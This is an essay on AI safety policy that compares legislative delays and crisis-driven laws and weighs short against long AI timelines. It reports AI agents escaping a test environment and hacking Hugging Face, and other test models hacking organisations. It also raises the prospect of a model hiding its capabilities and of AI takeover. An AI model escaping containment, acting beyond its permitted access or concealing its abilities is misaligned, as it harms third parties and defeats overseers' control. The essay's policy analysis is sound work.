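In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was close to what supporters of SB 1047 had warned about. But state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires a loss of control over a model to be reported if it causes death or injury, and otherwise covers only a few narrow categories of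 incident. Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original, stronger bill.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in August, served a subpoena on 29 September and sued on 16 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then provided little beyond public material in response to his subpoenas. OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

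SB 53, the first AI safety law in the country, was therefore in force when the incident happened, but officials still had to rely on older law. An advocate who asks only whether a law took effect in time would count SB 53 as a success.

### Whether weaker laws pass faster

The table sets out the lags so far. For both California bills, the first interval runs from Wiener's outline of September 2023.

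| Law | Proposal to introduction | Introduction to enactment | Enactment to duties | Duties to enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 14 months | 38 months | 42 months | Duties begin December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Added during negotiations | Same bill | 14 months | Fines possible after 12 months |
| California, SB 1047 | 5 months | Vetoed after 8 months | None | None |
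| California, SB 53 | 16 months | 9 months | 3 months | No clear case after 11 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | No clear starting date | 9 months | 12 months | Duties begin January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Adapted from other states' laws | Signed 9 months after SB 53 | 6 months, or 18 for audits | First duties begin January 2027 |

Considering speed alone, the state examples weaken the second premise. California went from an outline to binding duties in 28 months, despite a veto along the way. Illinois, which had a model to copy, signed a law nine months after California did. For a state, it is realistic to start a campaign in January 2027 and have a law in force two years later, as in the earlier example.

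But the second premise concerns laws strong enough to matter. Outside auditing is a useful marker of strength, since without it the public depends largely on companies' own accounts of whether they follow their safety plans. California's legislature approved audits that would have begun in January 2026. After Newsom's veto and New York's amendments, the first state-required audits will begin in January 2028. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures team expects, these audits will start too late to check how companies first use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI about two decades after the audits begin.

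SB 1047 suggests that strong laws are unlikely to pass rather than slow to pass. The legislature passed it slightly faster than it later passed SB 53, and the bill failed because the governor refused to sign it. Baumgartner and colleagues' results fit this reading, since 17 of the 30 changes in their first two years were significant. For someone with a short timeline, this would mean that a campaign begun today will probably fail but could still produce a strong law by 2028, which would be impossible if such laws were always slow.

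Some of the delay, however, does come from stronger requirements. Within three months of a law's signing, a company can publish a plan it has already written. An audit requires qualified auditors and agreed methods, and the EU's high-risk rules required standards that were still unfinished two years after the act passed. Singer and colleagues say that California, too, needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and assess companies' claims about them. This part of the delay depends more on preparation than on politics. Governments and private funders could shorten it by training auditors and drafting standards before any law requires them.

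It is also unclear whether Congress could act as quickly as the states did. In all three states, one party held the governorship and both chambers, and no minority could block a bill as 41 US senators can. The laws that passed had also lost many of the provisions that companies disliked most. Few legislators still opposed them, as the lopsided votes in Illinois and the 58 to 1 vote for the amendments in New York's Senate show, but Congress has not passed even a weakened law like these.

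Advocates may not need Congress, though, if state laws affect what companies do nationwide. Legislators told Dougherty (2026) that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws already amount to a national standard, because companies will develop and offer their most capable models in those states as well as elsewhere. That would change if Congress overrode the state laws with a federal one.

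In September 2026, sponsors of these laws wrote in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI's progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action." The signatories, who included Wiener and the two sponsors of the Illinois law, called on AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development, with outsiders able to verify each company's compliance. They said that such an agreement would not replace state, federal or international action.

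## Laws passed quickly after a shock

The lags discussed so far come from ordinary politics, in which legislators can put off a decision about AI for another year with little political consequence. After a disaster, they sometimes act within weeks. If an AI incident were frightening enough to have the same effect, the second premise would be too pessimistic, because Congress might pass in a month what would otherwise take four years. An advocate with a short timeline needs to know how often this happens and how much it shortens the legislative lag.

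### How a policy window opens

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix, often because of an accident or a worrying statistic. In the proposal stream, specialists circulate and revise ideas for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. In the political stream, elections, public mood and pressure from organised groups change what leaders are willing to do. A major law becomes possible when someone joins all three during what Kingdon called a policy window.

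Some policy windows are predictable, such as the expiry of an existing programme or the arrival of a new president, while others follow sudden events such as a plane crash. Windows close when officials decide they have done enough, when the event leaves the news, when sympathetic people lose their posts, or when nobody has a workable proposal. Advocates have little control over these conditions, except whether a workable proposal is ready.

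In his 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around." He thought his job was to keep alternative policies available until politicians needed them. gabsherm applies this lesson to AI, arguing that advocates need to draft bills and recruit supporters before the event that makes those bills passable. That event might be a warning shot, an alarming but survivable AI incident or capability demonstration that could move governments to act.

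Kingdon's model is easier to apply after a law has passed than before, because anyone can then find a problem, a proposal and some political will that preceded it. The model is more useful for explaining why a shock that seemed certain to produce a law did not.

### What an emergency shortens

The table counts the days from each shock to the president's signature, and then shows how soon the law had any effect.

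| Shock | Law | Days to signature | Origin of the text | First effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid national emergency, 13 March 2020 | CARES Act | 14 | Existing loan, unemployment and tax-rebate schemes | Business loans after 7 days |
| Lehman Brothers' failure, 15 September 2008 | Bank rescue | 18 | Treasury plan from months earlier | Payments to banks after 25 days |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act | 45 | Powers the Justice Department already wanted | Most powers at once |
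| Bombing of Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act | 360 | Senate bill written after the bombing | New commission in charge after 5 months |
| SolarWinds hack, public on 13 December 2020 | Cyber incident reporting law | 457 | Commission report from 9 months earlier | No duty to report after 43 months |

The USA PATRIOT Act expanded the government's surveillance powers. Attorney General John Ashcroft sent Congress a draft eight days after the September 11 attacks, which was possible because much of it came from older proposals. The Clinton administration had asked for some of the same wiretapping powers after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, but Congress left them out of the law it passed in 1996. In October 2001 the House Judiciary Committee approved a more restrained bill 36 to 0. House leaders then replaced it overnight with a text closer to the Senate's, and few members had time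 to read the new version.

The CARES Act, a relief package of about $2.2 trillion, passed even faster, although nobody had a pandemic relief bill of that size ready. Its drafters adapted existing programmes, basing the small-business loans on a federal guarantee scheme and the aid for self-employed workers on a programme for victims of natural disasters. Every unemployed worker got the same extra $600 a week because many states' computers were too old to calculate a share of each person's former wages.

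A bill drafted before a shock can still lose to one written afterward, as happened with atomic energy in 1945 and 1946. War Department lawyers had drafted a bill before the atomic bombings of Japan, and its sponsors introduced it in October 1945. Scientists who had worked on the bomb came to Washington to oppose the bill's large role for the armed forces and its harsh penalties for breaches of secrecy. In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put a civilian commission in charge, and President Truman signed it the following August. Opponents had time to write a better bill because the window stayed open for a year, which it would not have done in March 2020.

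The cyber law, CIRCIA, most closely resembles an AI safety law. It followed the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian hackers used a software company's updates to break into federal agencies and private firms. Nine months before the hack became public, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber defence, published more than 80 recommendations, including compulsory reporting of serious incidents. The government carried out roughly 80% of them over the next five years, by gabsherm's count. But the reporting law needed more than one shock. Even after criminals shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast in May 2021, negotiators left the measure out of that year's defence bill. Congress passed it inside a spending bill in March 2022, two weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

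The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) had little effect for years after it passed. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours, but only once a federal agency finishes the detailed rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline.

An emergency therefore shortens some parts of legislative lag far more than others. The three fastest laws gave money or powers to agencies that already existed. CIRCIA put a new duty on private companies, which meant defining who had to report what. It was the slowest to pass and by far the slowest to take effect. A law that let an existing official halt a dangerous AI model could plausibly move as fast as the PATRIOT Act. A law that required outside tests of every new model would face the same shortage of auditors and agreed methods as in ordinary times.

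The bank rescue, the PATRIOT Act and CIRCIA all grew out of relationships inside government, as gabsherm acknowledges. They show that lawmakers adopt prepared texts, but not that campaigners outside government can get theirs adopted.

### Shocks that changed no federal law

Lists of famous emergency laws omit the shocks after which Congress failed to act. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers in polls, and a Democratic and a Republican senator wrote an amendment extending checks to gun shows and online sales. The Senate voted on it 124 days after the shooting, and it got 54 of the 60 votes it needed. New York had passed a much stricter law of its own within 32 days of the shooting. Congress passed a modest gun law only in June 2022, after a school shooting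 in Uvalde, Texas.

After the Sandy Hook shooting, nobody disputed the problem, and a proposal to address it had sponsors in both parties. The proposal failed in the political stream, where a determined minority could use the Senate's rules to block it. This is a discouraging precedent for advocates of AI legislation, because better drafting would probably not have changed the result.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal had a similar outcome in Washington and a more hopeful one in California. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg for hours, but Congress passed no general privacy law in the next five years. In California, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart had been preparing a ballot measure on privacy since 2017. To persuade him to withdraw it, legislators passed a privacy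 law in a week, and the governor signed it 103 days after the scandal broke. Mactaggart held no office, so outsiders can sometimes do what the Treasury did in 2008. But unlike most advocates, he could put his own text before voters if legislators refused to act.

### The alarms of 2026

The events of 2026 are a fairer test because nobody chose them for having produced a law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already raised fears about cyberattacks when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then disclosed that its own test models had hacked other organisations, according to a letter of 10 August from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). Common Dreams reported the warning from Casar and 18 other House Democrats, who wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to hold open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. Two weeks later another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, set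 out to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act and get the bill a markup in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Like the European campaigners who amended the AI Act, he was trying to save time by working through an existing bill.

Attention peaked in the second week of September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging members to pass basic safety legislation immediately. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Coxon's resignation was the main reason Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a bill. People close to the talks thought the bill was the only realistic chance to pass a safety law before the November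 election.

The House had one more week of work before a long recess. On 11 September, *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings* (Solender, 2026) described a letter asking Johnson to keep members in Washington until Congress had advanced AI safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quotes Democrats who accepted that reasonable people might disagree about how to regulate AI, but not about the need to act. By 16 September, 107 Democrats and no Republicans had signed the appeal (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). Johnson did not cancel the recess, and the House left that week, planning to return on 9 November, after the election.

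Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Senator Thune, the majority leader, was unsure whether his own bill would attract any support, and its text was still unpublished. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that neither party had united behind a plan and that no bill seemed to have enough support. Democrats also had a reason to wait, because they expected to win at least one chamber in November. According to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), they appeared ready to wait until January.

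A few senators kept trying to pass AI bills. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, to pass a bill requiring companies to build an off switch into their models. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that without unanimous consent, passing an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the weeks after it. At the end of September, the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the election concerned the technology's effect on electricity bills, and News From The States' *Dumbfounds us all* (2026) called that measure "relatively toothless."

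No federal AI safety statute had followed the alarms by the election or by early December. The president's accord with the companies in late September was voluntary. On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on the most capable AI systems. Two were new that week, and all three were still proposals.

In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was in place, but the policy and political streams had not joined it. Dozens of AI bills were in circulation by mid-September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), so leaders had no obvious bill to put to a vote. The political stream was probably the larger obstacle. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy seldom changes while the administration defends it, and in September 2026 the president was mocking the idea that there was a problem. A single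 agreed bill might have made his position more awkward, but a House vote on it that week still seems very unlikely.

The alarms did change the proposals. Hashim and colleagues observe that within a few months, vague calls to do something had become detailed bills that were stronger than any before them. It is also too early to call the year a failure by CIRCIA's standard. A law that took as long after the Hugging Face hack as CIRCIA took after SolarWinds would reach the president in October 2027. That would be quick for someone who expects AGI in the 2040s, but not for someone who shares the AI Futures team's forecast.

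California again acted while the federal government did not. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two bills, one creating a system of independent bodies to assess new frontier models and the other a register of AI auditors. Both had been before the legislature since early 2025, so the hack did not prompt them, though it may have helped them pass. LaCasse reports a deadline of January 2028 for the first and January 2029 for the second, which is too late to help if timelines are very short.

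### A ready proposal without a shock

A well-prepared bill has not been enough to get a law on DNA synthesis through Congress. Companies sell made-to-order DNA and RNA to laboratories, and someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus could order its parts. Many suppliers voluntarily screen orders by checking each one against known threats and checking who the customer is, but US law doesn't require this.

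In February 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to mandate screening and require suppliers to keep sales records. They argued that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept most attackers from obtaining biological weapons. The other signers included dozens of scientists and security experts, as well as DNA suppliers that the law would regulate (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the nonpartisan Institute for Progress. One of the foundation's fellows called the request "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial."

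Five months later, Congress had still not passed the bill. The White House issued a screening policy on 5 November, 15 months after the deadline in the president's own order. The policy binds only people and institutions that take federal money for life sciences research, and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to merge the Senate bill with a similar House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress. Even on that schedule, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to write the rules.

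This counts against the view that AI safety advocates mainly lack positioning. The screening bill had the sponsors, industry support and simple demand that a pre-positioned proposal needs. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles the bill faces. The bill also lacked a relevant shock. The alarms of 2026 were about hacking and loss of control, which gave leaders little reason to prioritize a bill about DNA, and even a bill with little opposition can wait indefinitely if leaders see no urgency. The bill would probably pass within weeks of an attack with an engineered pathogen, but by then the harm it was meant to prevent would have occurred.

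### Doubts about relying on a warning shot

A dangerous AI system might give no warning. A model capable enough to cause a catastrophe may also be able to hide its capabilities until nobody can stop it, and in a fast takeoff the period when accidents are survivable might last only weeks. Several alarms came within six months in 2026, which answers part of this worry, but an incident large enough to move a hostile president and still small enough to survive may never come. Even then, preparation has some value, because Congress passes a defence bill and spending bills almost every year, and these provide predictable opportunities to legislate. CIRCIA became law as part of one of these bills.

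The warning may also come too late. Suppose a shock occurs on 1 July 2027 and the last useful day for a law is 31 December, 183 days later. A law that moved as fast as the bank rescue, the CARES Act or the PATRIOT Act would be in time, but one as slow as the Atomic Energy Act or CIRCIA would not reach the president by then. If takeoff left only a month, even the PATRIOT Act's 45 days would be too long. The best response is to draft a law so that at least one strong power takes effect the day it is signed. The draft SAFE AI Act, now before Congress, would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, though Hashim and colleagues complain that most of its other measures would wait 18 months.

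Legislators may draw different lessons from the same event. After the Hugging Face hack, Republican Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" and began an investigation, while Johnson worried about losing to China. An AI-assisted cyberattack could just as easily lead to more money for cyber defence as to limits on AI. Covid was a far larger shock than anything AI has yet caused. Congress spent trillions on relief but funded only a small part of the White House's 2021 plan to spend $65 billion on preventing the next pandemic. People in an emergency want help with the current disaster, while arguments for AI safety laws are usually about preventing a worse one in the future.

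gabsherm recommends circulating clear definitions of the problem beforehand, so that companies' talking points don't fill the gap in the first days. That would help more if some trusted body could establish the facts quickly. The government had one for cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it dissolved the board in the middle of an investigation.

Laws passed in a hurry can also be bad laws, and Dean Ball's fear about premature rules applies especially to them. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the government had used a PATRIOT Act clause on business records to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the act in the House, said Congress had never meant to allow this. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraudsters took between $100 billion and $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic.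 The Atomic Energy Act cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped build the bomb, and Congress took 12 years to restore it fully.

Advocates of preparation reply that hasty drafting causes such mistakes and that a bill experts have criticised for two years will contain fewer of them. This argument is persuasive for the CARES Act, whose drafters had no time to design checks against fraud, but less so for the PATRIOT Act, whose most disputed powers came from people who had wanted them for years and used the emergency to escape scrutiny. Expiry dates offer only limited protection. Congress set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to lapse at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. Preparing a bill in advance improves the law only if critics see the text before the crisis, so advocates have to publish it and accept the attacks.

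Technology companies can also prepare for a shock. By gabsherm's count, the industry has more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, so it is better placed than its critics to get a draft bill to the right legislators immediately afterward. That bill might override state laws and put little in their place.

### What has to be ready beforehand

Advocates first need a bill short enough for leaders to negotiate from and precise enough to hold up under review by lawyers and engineers. The legislative staff who would handle it need to have read it before the crisis and to trust the people who wrote it, because members of Congress turn to their own staff before outside experts. The bill also needs sponsors in both parties, since 41 senators can block it even in an emergency.

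Rival sponsors should settle their main disagreements early, in a quiet year when they can bargain for months, because the week before a recess is too short. In September 2026 the hardest disagreement was over whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, had said in March that preemption would be among the most difficult issues Congress faced, according to NPR. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which cost it support among Democrats and safety advocates.

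A bill also needs a way onto the floor. In early September, when the House still had time left, Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around* (2026) reported that any action would probably be limited to must-pass bills. Advocates who had already agreed with a committee chair to attach their text to the defence bill would not have needed Johnson to cancel anything.

Once a law passes, the government must be able to use it. An order to halt a model does little if no official can tell which model is dangerous or check that the company has obeyed. Building that ability, like training auditors, can start before any crisis or statute. An emergency also speeds it up less than any other part of the process, so an advocate who expects a warning shot in 2027 has reason to begin there.

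## Weighing short timelines against long ones

An advocacy group with ten staff can't prepare for a shock in 2027 and also spend six years building support for a law in 2033. Strategists choose between such plans by asking how likely each timeline is and how much good a plan would do if that timeline were correct, which is called leverage. Two people who agree about when AI will arrive may still choose different work because they disagree about leverage.

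### A formula for comparing timelines

For a campaign to pass a law against catastrophic risk, the reasoning comes down to one sum over the possible timelines T:

value = Σ p(T) × Δq(T) × r(T) × v(T)

The probability of a timeline, p, comes from the forecasts discussed earlier. The campaign changes the chance that a law binds companies in time by Δq, and such a law would lower the probability of catastrophe by r. The value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe is v. The campaign's leverage on that timeline is Δq × r × v.

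The numbers in the example below are invented, except for the ratios between the values of v, which follow estimates from the research organisation Forethought. One unit of value is the value of a future without catastrophe on a short timeline.

| Timeline | p | Δq | r | v | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.000060 | 19% |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.000224 | 73% |
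| Long | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.000025 | 8% |

The campaign gets almost three-quarters of its value from medium timelines, even though the law would remove twice as much risk on short ones. This is mainly because the campaign is four times as likely on medium timelines to secure a timely law that would not otherwise pass in time. If it raised the chance of a timely law by two percentage points on short timelines, as it does on medium ones, short timelines would account for 49% of its value instead of 19%, and medium timelines for 46%.

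Plausible changes to the other inputs have less effect. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe might set every v to 1, but medium timelines would still have 64% of the value. Doubling the probability of short timelines to 0.6, and cutting the other two to 0.25 and 0.15, would raise the share for short timelines to 44%, but medium timelines would still have 51%.

The ranking therefore depends on Δq, the number advocates know least about. Baumgartner and colleagues measured how often federal policy changes, but not how much any one campaign added to the odds, so an estimate of Δq could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If no law can take effect before the last useful day of a short timeline, Δq is zero and that timeline adds nothing to the sum, however likely or dangerous it is.

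Small changes in forecasts matter much less. *Enough about AI timelines* argues that an intervention is probably too fragile to pursue if its worth depends on every such change. The example campaign is less fragile, since moving five percentage points of probability from medium to short timelines lowers its total value by only about 6%.

### Forethought's estimates

The ratios for v come from *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill. They were responding to the view that effort matters most if AI comes very soon, because few others will be ready and AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is more likely.

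Taylor and MacAskill compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American companies is very probably the first to automate it, and capabilities then rise fast, mainly through better software. Governments have barely adopted AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. People working on AI safety are rich from their investments in AI companies but can't spend most of the money usefully in time.

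On a 2035 timeline, China or a company that isn't now among the leaders might be ahead, and governments will have had almost a decade to get used to AI. On a 2045 timeline, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, takeoff is probably slower, and safety researchers will have had nearly two more decades to work out what to do. Taylor and MacAskill give the example of backing a candidate for state office or a junior national one, which is worth more on these two later timelines because the candidate has time to rise to a more powerful post.

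They then separate two ways of improving the future. Let S be the probability of avoiding AI takeover and V the value of the future if humanity avoids it, counting a future after takeover as worth zero. The expected value of the future is then S × V. Raising S by ΔS adds ΔS × V, which they call takeover impact, and raising V by ΔV adds S × ΔV, which they call trajectory impact. For example, a law that forces companies to keep dangerous models contained mostly raises S, while a law that stops a president from using AI to seize power mostly raises V.

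The formula above covers only the first kind, since Δq × r corresponds to ΔS. It therefore undervalues laws against the abuse of power, such as the limits on automated armies that Amodei has in mind.

Taylor and MacAskill estimate that a future without takeover is worth 30 to 50% more on a medium timeline than on a short one, and 55 to 90% more on a medium timeline than on a long one. If the first figure is 50%, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on a 2035 timeline would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points on a 2027 timeline to have more impact there.

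They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that bar, but most donors probably don't. Nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on new projects within a year or two, whereas a slower takeoff might let donors pay for large numbers of AI workers that humans still control. Longer timelines also give resources time to grow. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, at 10 to 25% a year. At that pace, its resources would grow two- to sixfold between 2027 and 2035. But governments and other donors would probably be spending more by then too, so the community would have fewer gaps to fill.

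For trajectory impact, they tentatively favour long timelines. Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover if it has longer to prepare, so an improvement to V is more likely to matter. They are unsure whether V is easier to improve with more time. Researchers would understand the problems better, but safety advocates would probably have less influence over the developer of the most capable AI, especially if that were a government or a Chinese company.

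A lobbyist who already knows the right committee staff resembles the direct worker, and a foundation deciding whether to start a new advocacy group resembles the donor. The comparison is imperfect because a safety researcher can reduce risk this month, while a lobbyist reduces it only once a law takes effect.

### How the appendix gets its numbers

Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance that it will be nearly ideal. They each estimated four probabilities and multiplied them together. Each probability is conditional on humanity having avoided takeover and the failures listed above it.

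| Probability of | Taylor, 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
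| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

In her first entry, on a 2027 timeline, Taylor gives China a 10% chance and the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. She puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50% if China wins and 22% if the United States does. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. By 2045 she thinks an American coup is much less likely but a Chinese lead is five times as likely, and the two changes nearly cancel out.

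MacAskill's products are between a fifth and a third of Taylor's, mostly because he is far more pessimistic about the values of whoever ends up in charge. But only the ratios matter for choosing between timelines, and the two are closer on those. On Taylor's numbers, a medium-timeline future is worth 1.29 times as much as a short-timeline one and 1.93 times as much as a long-timeline one. On MacAskill's, the ratios are 1.54 and 1.58. Taylor's four entries for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower her 1.93 to about 1.75.

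That slip matters less than the doubts the two raise themselves. Taylor describes most of her entries as "illegible guesses." Before the exercise, both expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, because short ones seemed chaotic. They changed their minds largely because China might lead by then, and they admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines first. They care less about the numbers than about the principle that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future it saves is good.

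Their rough agreement isn't very reassuring, since they wrote the note together. A reader who doesn't think Chinese leadership would make the future so much worse should also give long timelines a higher v. MacAskill himself mentions one way Chinese leadership might help, which he credits to Taylor. If AI floods the world with persuasive but false ideologies, a society whose government controls information might cope better than an open one. None of this should decide the matter for a legislative campaigner, because an error in v distorts the sum far less than an error in Δq.

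### Arguments for acting as though AI will come soon

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney, who writes about AI strategy, accepts Ord's case for a broad distribution and suggests that people plan around roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. He finds it hard to weigh the reasons on each side but thinks those for short timelines are a bit stronger. He also thinks US government policy work matters on nearly all timelines, while Chinese domestic policy matters more on medium and long ones.

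One of his reasons is neglectedness. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on its risks, so each of them should count for more. Scheduling also matters. Suppose AI will arrive in either 2031 or 2036, with equal probability, and a movement of fixed size splits its time evenly between preparing for each. If AI doesn't arrive in 2031, everyone spends the next five years preparing for 2036, which then gets three times as much work as 2031 did. To give the two dates equal effort, the whole movement would have to work on 2031 first.

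However, scarcity makes an extra person more valuable only where a few people can achieve something. A lone researcher can make a discovery, but an extra lobbyist adds little to a bill that is 20 votes short in the Senate. Short timelines may also be less neglected than they look. Governments mostly ignore them, but Ord observes in his Forethought essay that people already working on AI risk hear many more pleas for short-timeline work than for long-timeline work. He suspects that some of these people are betting on early AI rather than just hedging against it.

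Delaney's second reason is that the near future is easier to predict. An advocate planning for 2028 knows roughly which companies will lead, how their models will work and who will be president. A forecast made four years ago gives some idea of how far to trust this. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Campos, writing as simeon_c (2022), gave an 85% chance that if AGI came before 2030, an organisation already trying to build it would succeed. He thought OpenAI or DeepMind most likely, then one of the technology giants, and last a new company such as Adept, Inflection or Character. He didn't name Anthropic, which now has one of the strongest models in the world. The general forecast may still come true, since Anthropic was already building models in 2022, but an advocate who had used the list to decide which companies to build relationships with would have missed one of the most important.

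Being able to predict the political situation also does little for advocates if they can predict that they will fail. They can plan around the fact that a president who mocks AI warnings will hold office until January 2029, but having him in office makes a federal law harder to pass. Delaney gives this as a reason to work on longer timelines, since the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to listen.

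*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) shows that putting numbers on such arguments can reverse a decision. It starts from Greenblatt's estimates of when the most important decisions will come, then triples the weight of the years before 2029, because effort for those years is scarcer and easier to aim, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. This raises the share before 2029 from 15% to 44% and lowers the share after 2036 from 40% to 13%, while the share for the years between barely changes.

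He applies this to someone considering a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028 that would make them 40% more effective afterwards. Under the original shares they should take the degree, but under the weighted shares they should go straight to work, because studying would take up the years that now count most. The weighting would also reverse the advice for an advocacy group that spent those two years only building its strength.

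The threefold weight has a weak basis. tlevin adapted it from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and he warns that his multipliers may be completely wrong. The weight also differs sharply from the worked example, in which the campaign has about a third as much leverage on a short timeline as on a medium one. To have three times as much, the campaign would need to raise the chance of a timely law on a short timeline by 4.2 percentage points rather than 0.5. An effect that large might be realistic for someone who could persuade a company to change its practices next month, but expecting it from a campaign to pass a federal statute by the end of 2027 would take unusual confidence.

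### Where the danger is, and where effort can change it

Short timelines may also contain most of the danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% if AI arrives in the earliest fifth of a person's probability distribution over arrival dates, and 10% otherwise. The overall risk is then 16%, and half of it comes from that earliest fifth. Delaney calls working on these early scenarios "firefighting" and thinks it makes sense for people who consider catastrophe fairly unlikely overall.

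People who consider catastrophe very likely can reason in the opposite direction. If humanity almost certainly won't survive AI that comes early, then it survives mostly in futures where AI comes late, and effort should go toward those futures. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", a card player's term for planning around the few cards that could still win the hand.

Under a common model of success, effort can do more good on either short or long timelines, depending on the risk each carries. Suppose the chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as preparation improves. A small improvement in preparation then raises that chance in proportion to s × (1 − s), where s is the current chance of success. The product is 0.25 when s is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10%, and about 0.01 when it is 1%. The same improvement therefore does almost three times as much good at 50% as at 10%,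 and about 25 times as much as at 1%. If short timelines carry a 40% risk of a bad outcome and long ones 10%, effort does more good on the short ones. If short timelines carry a 99% risk and long ones 50%, it does far more good on the long ones.

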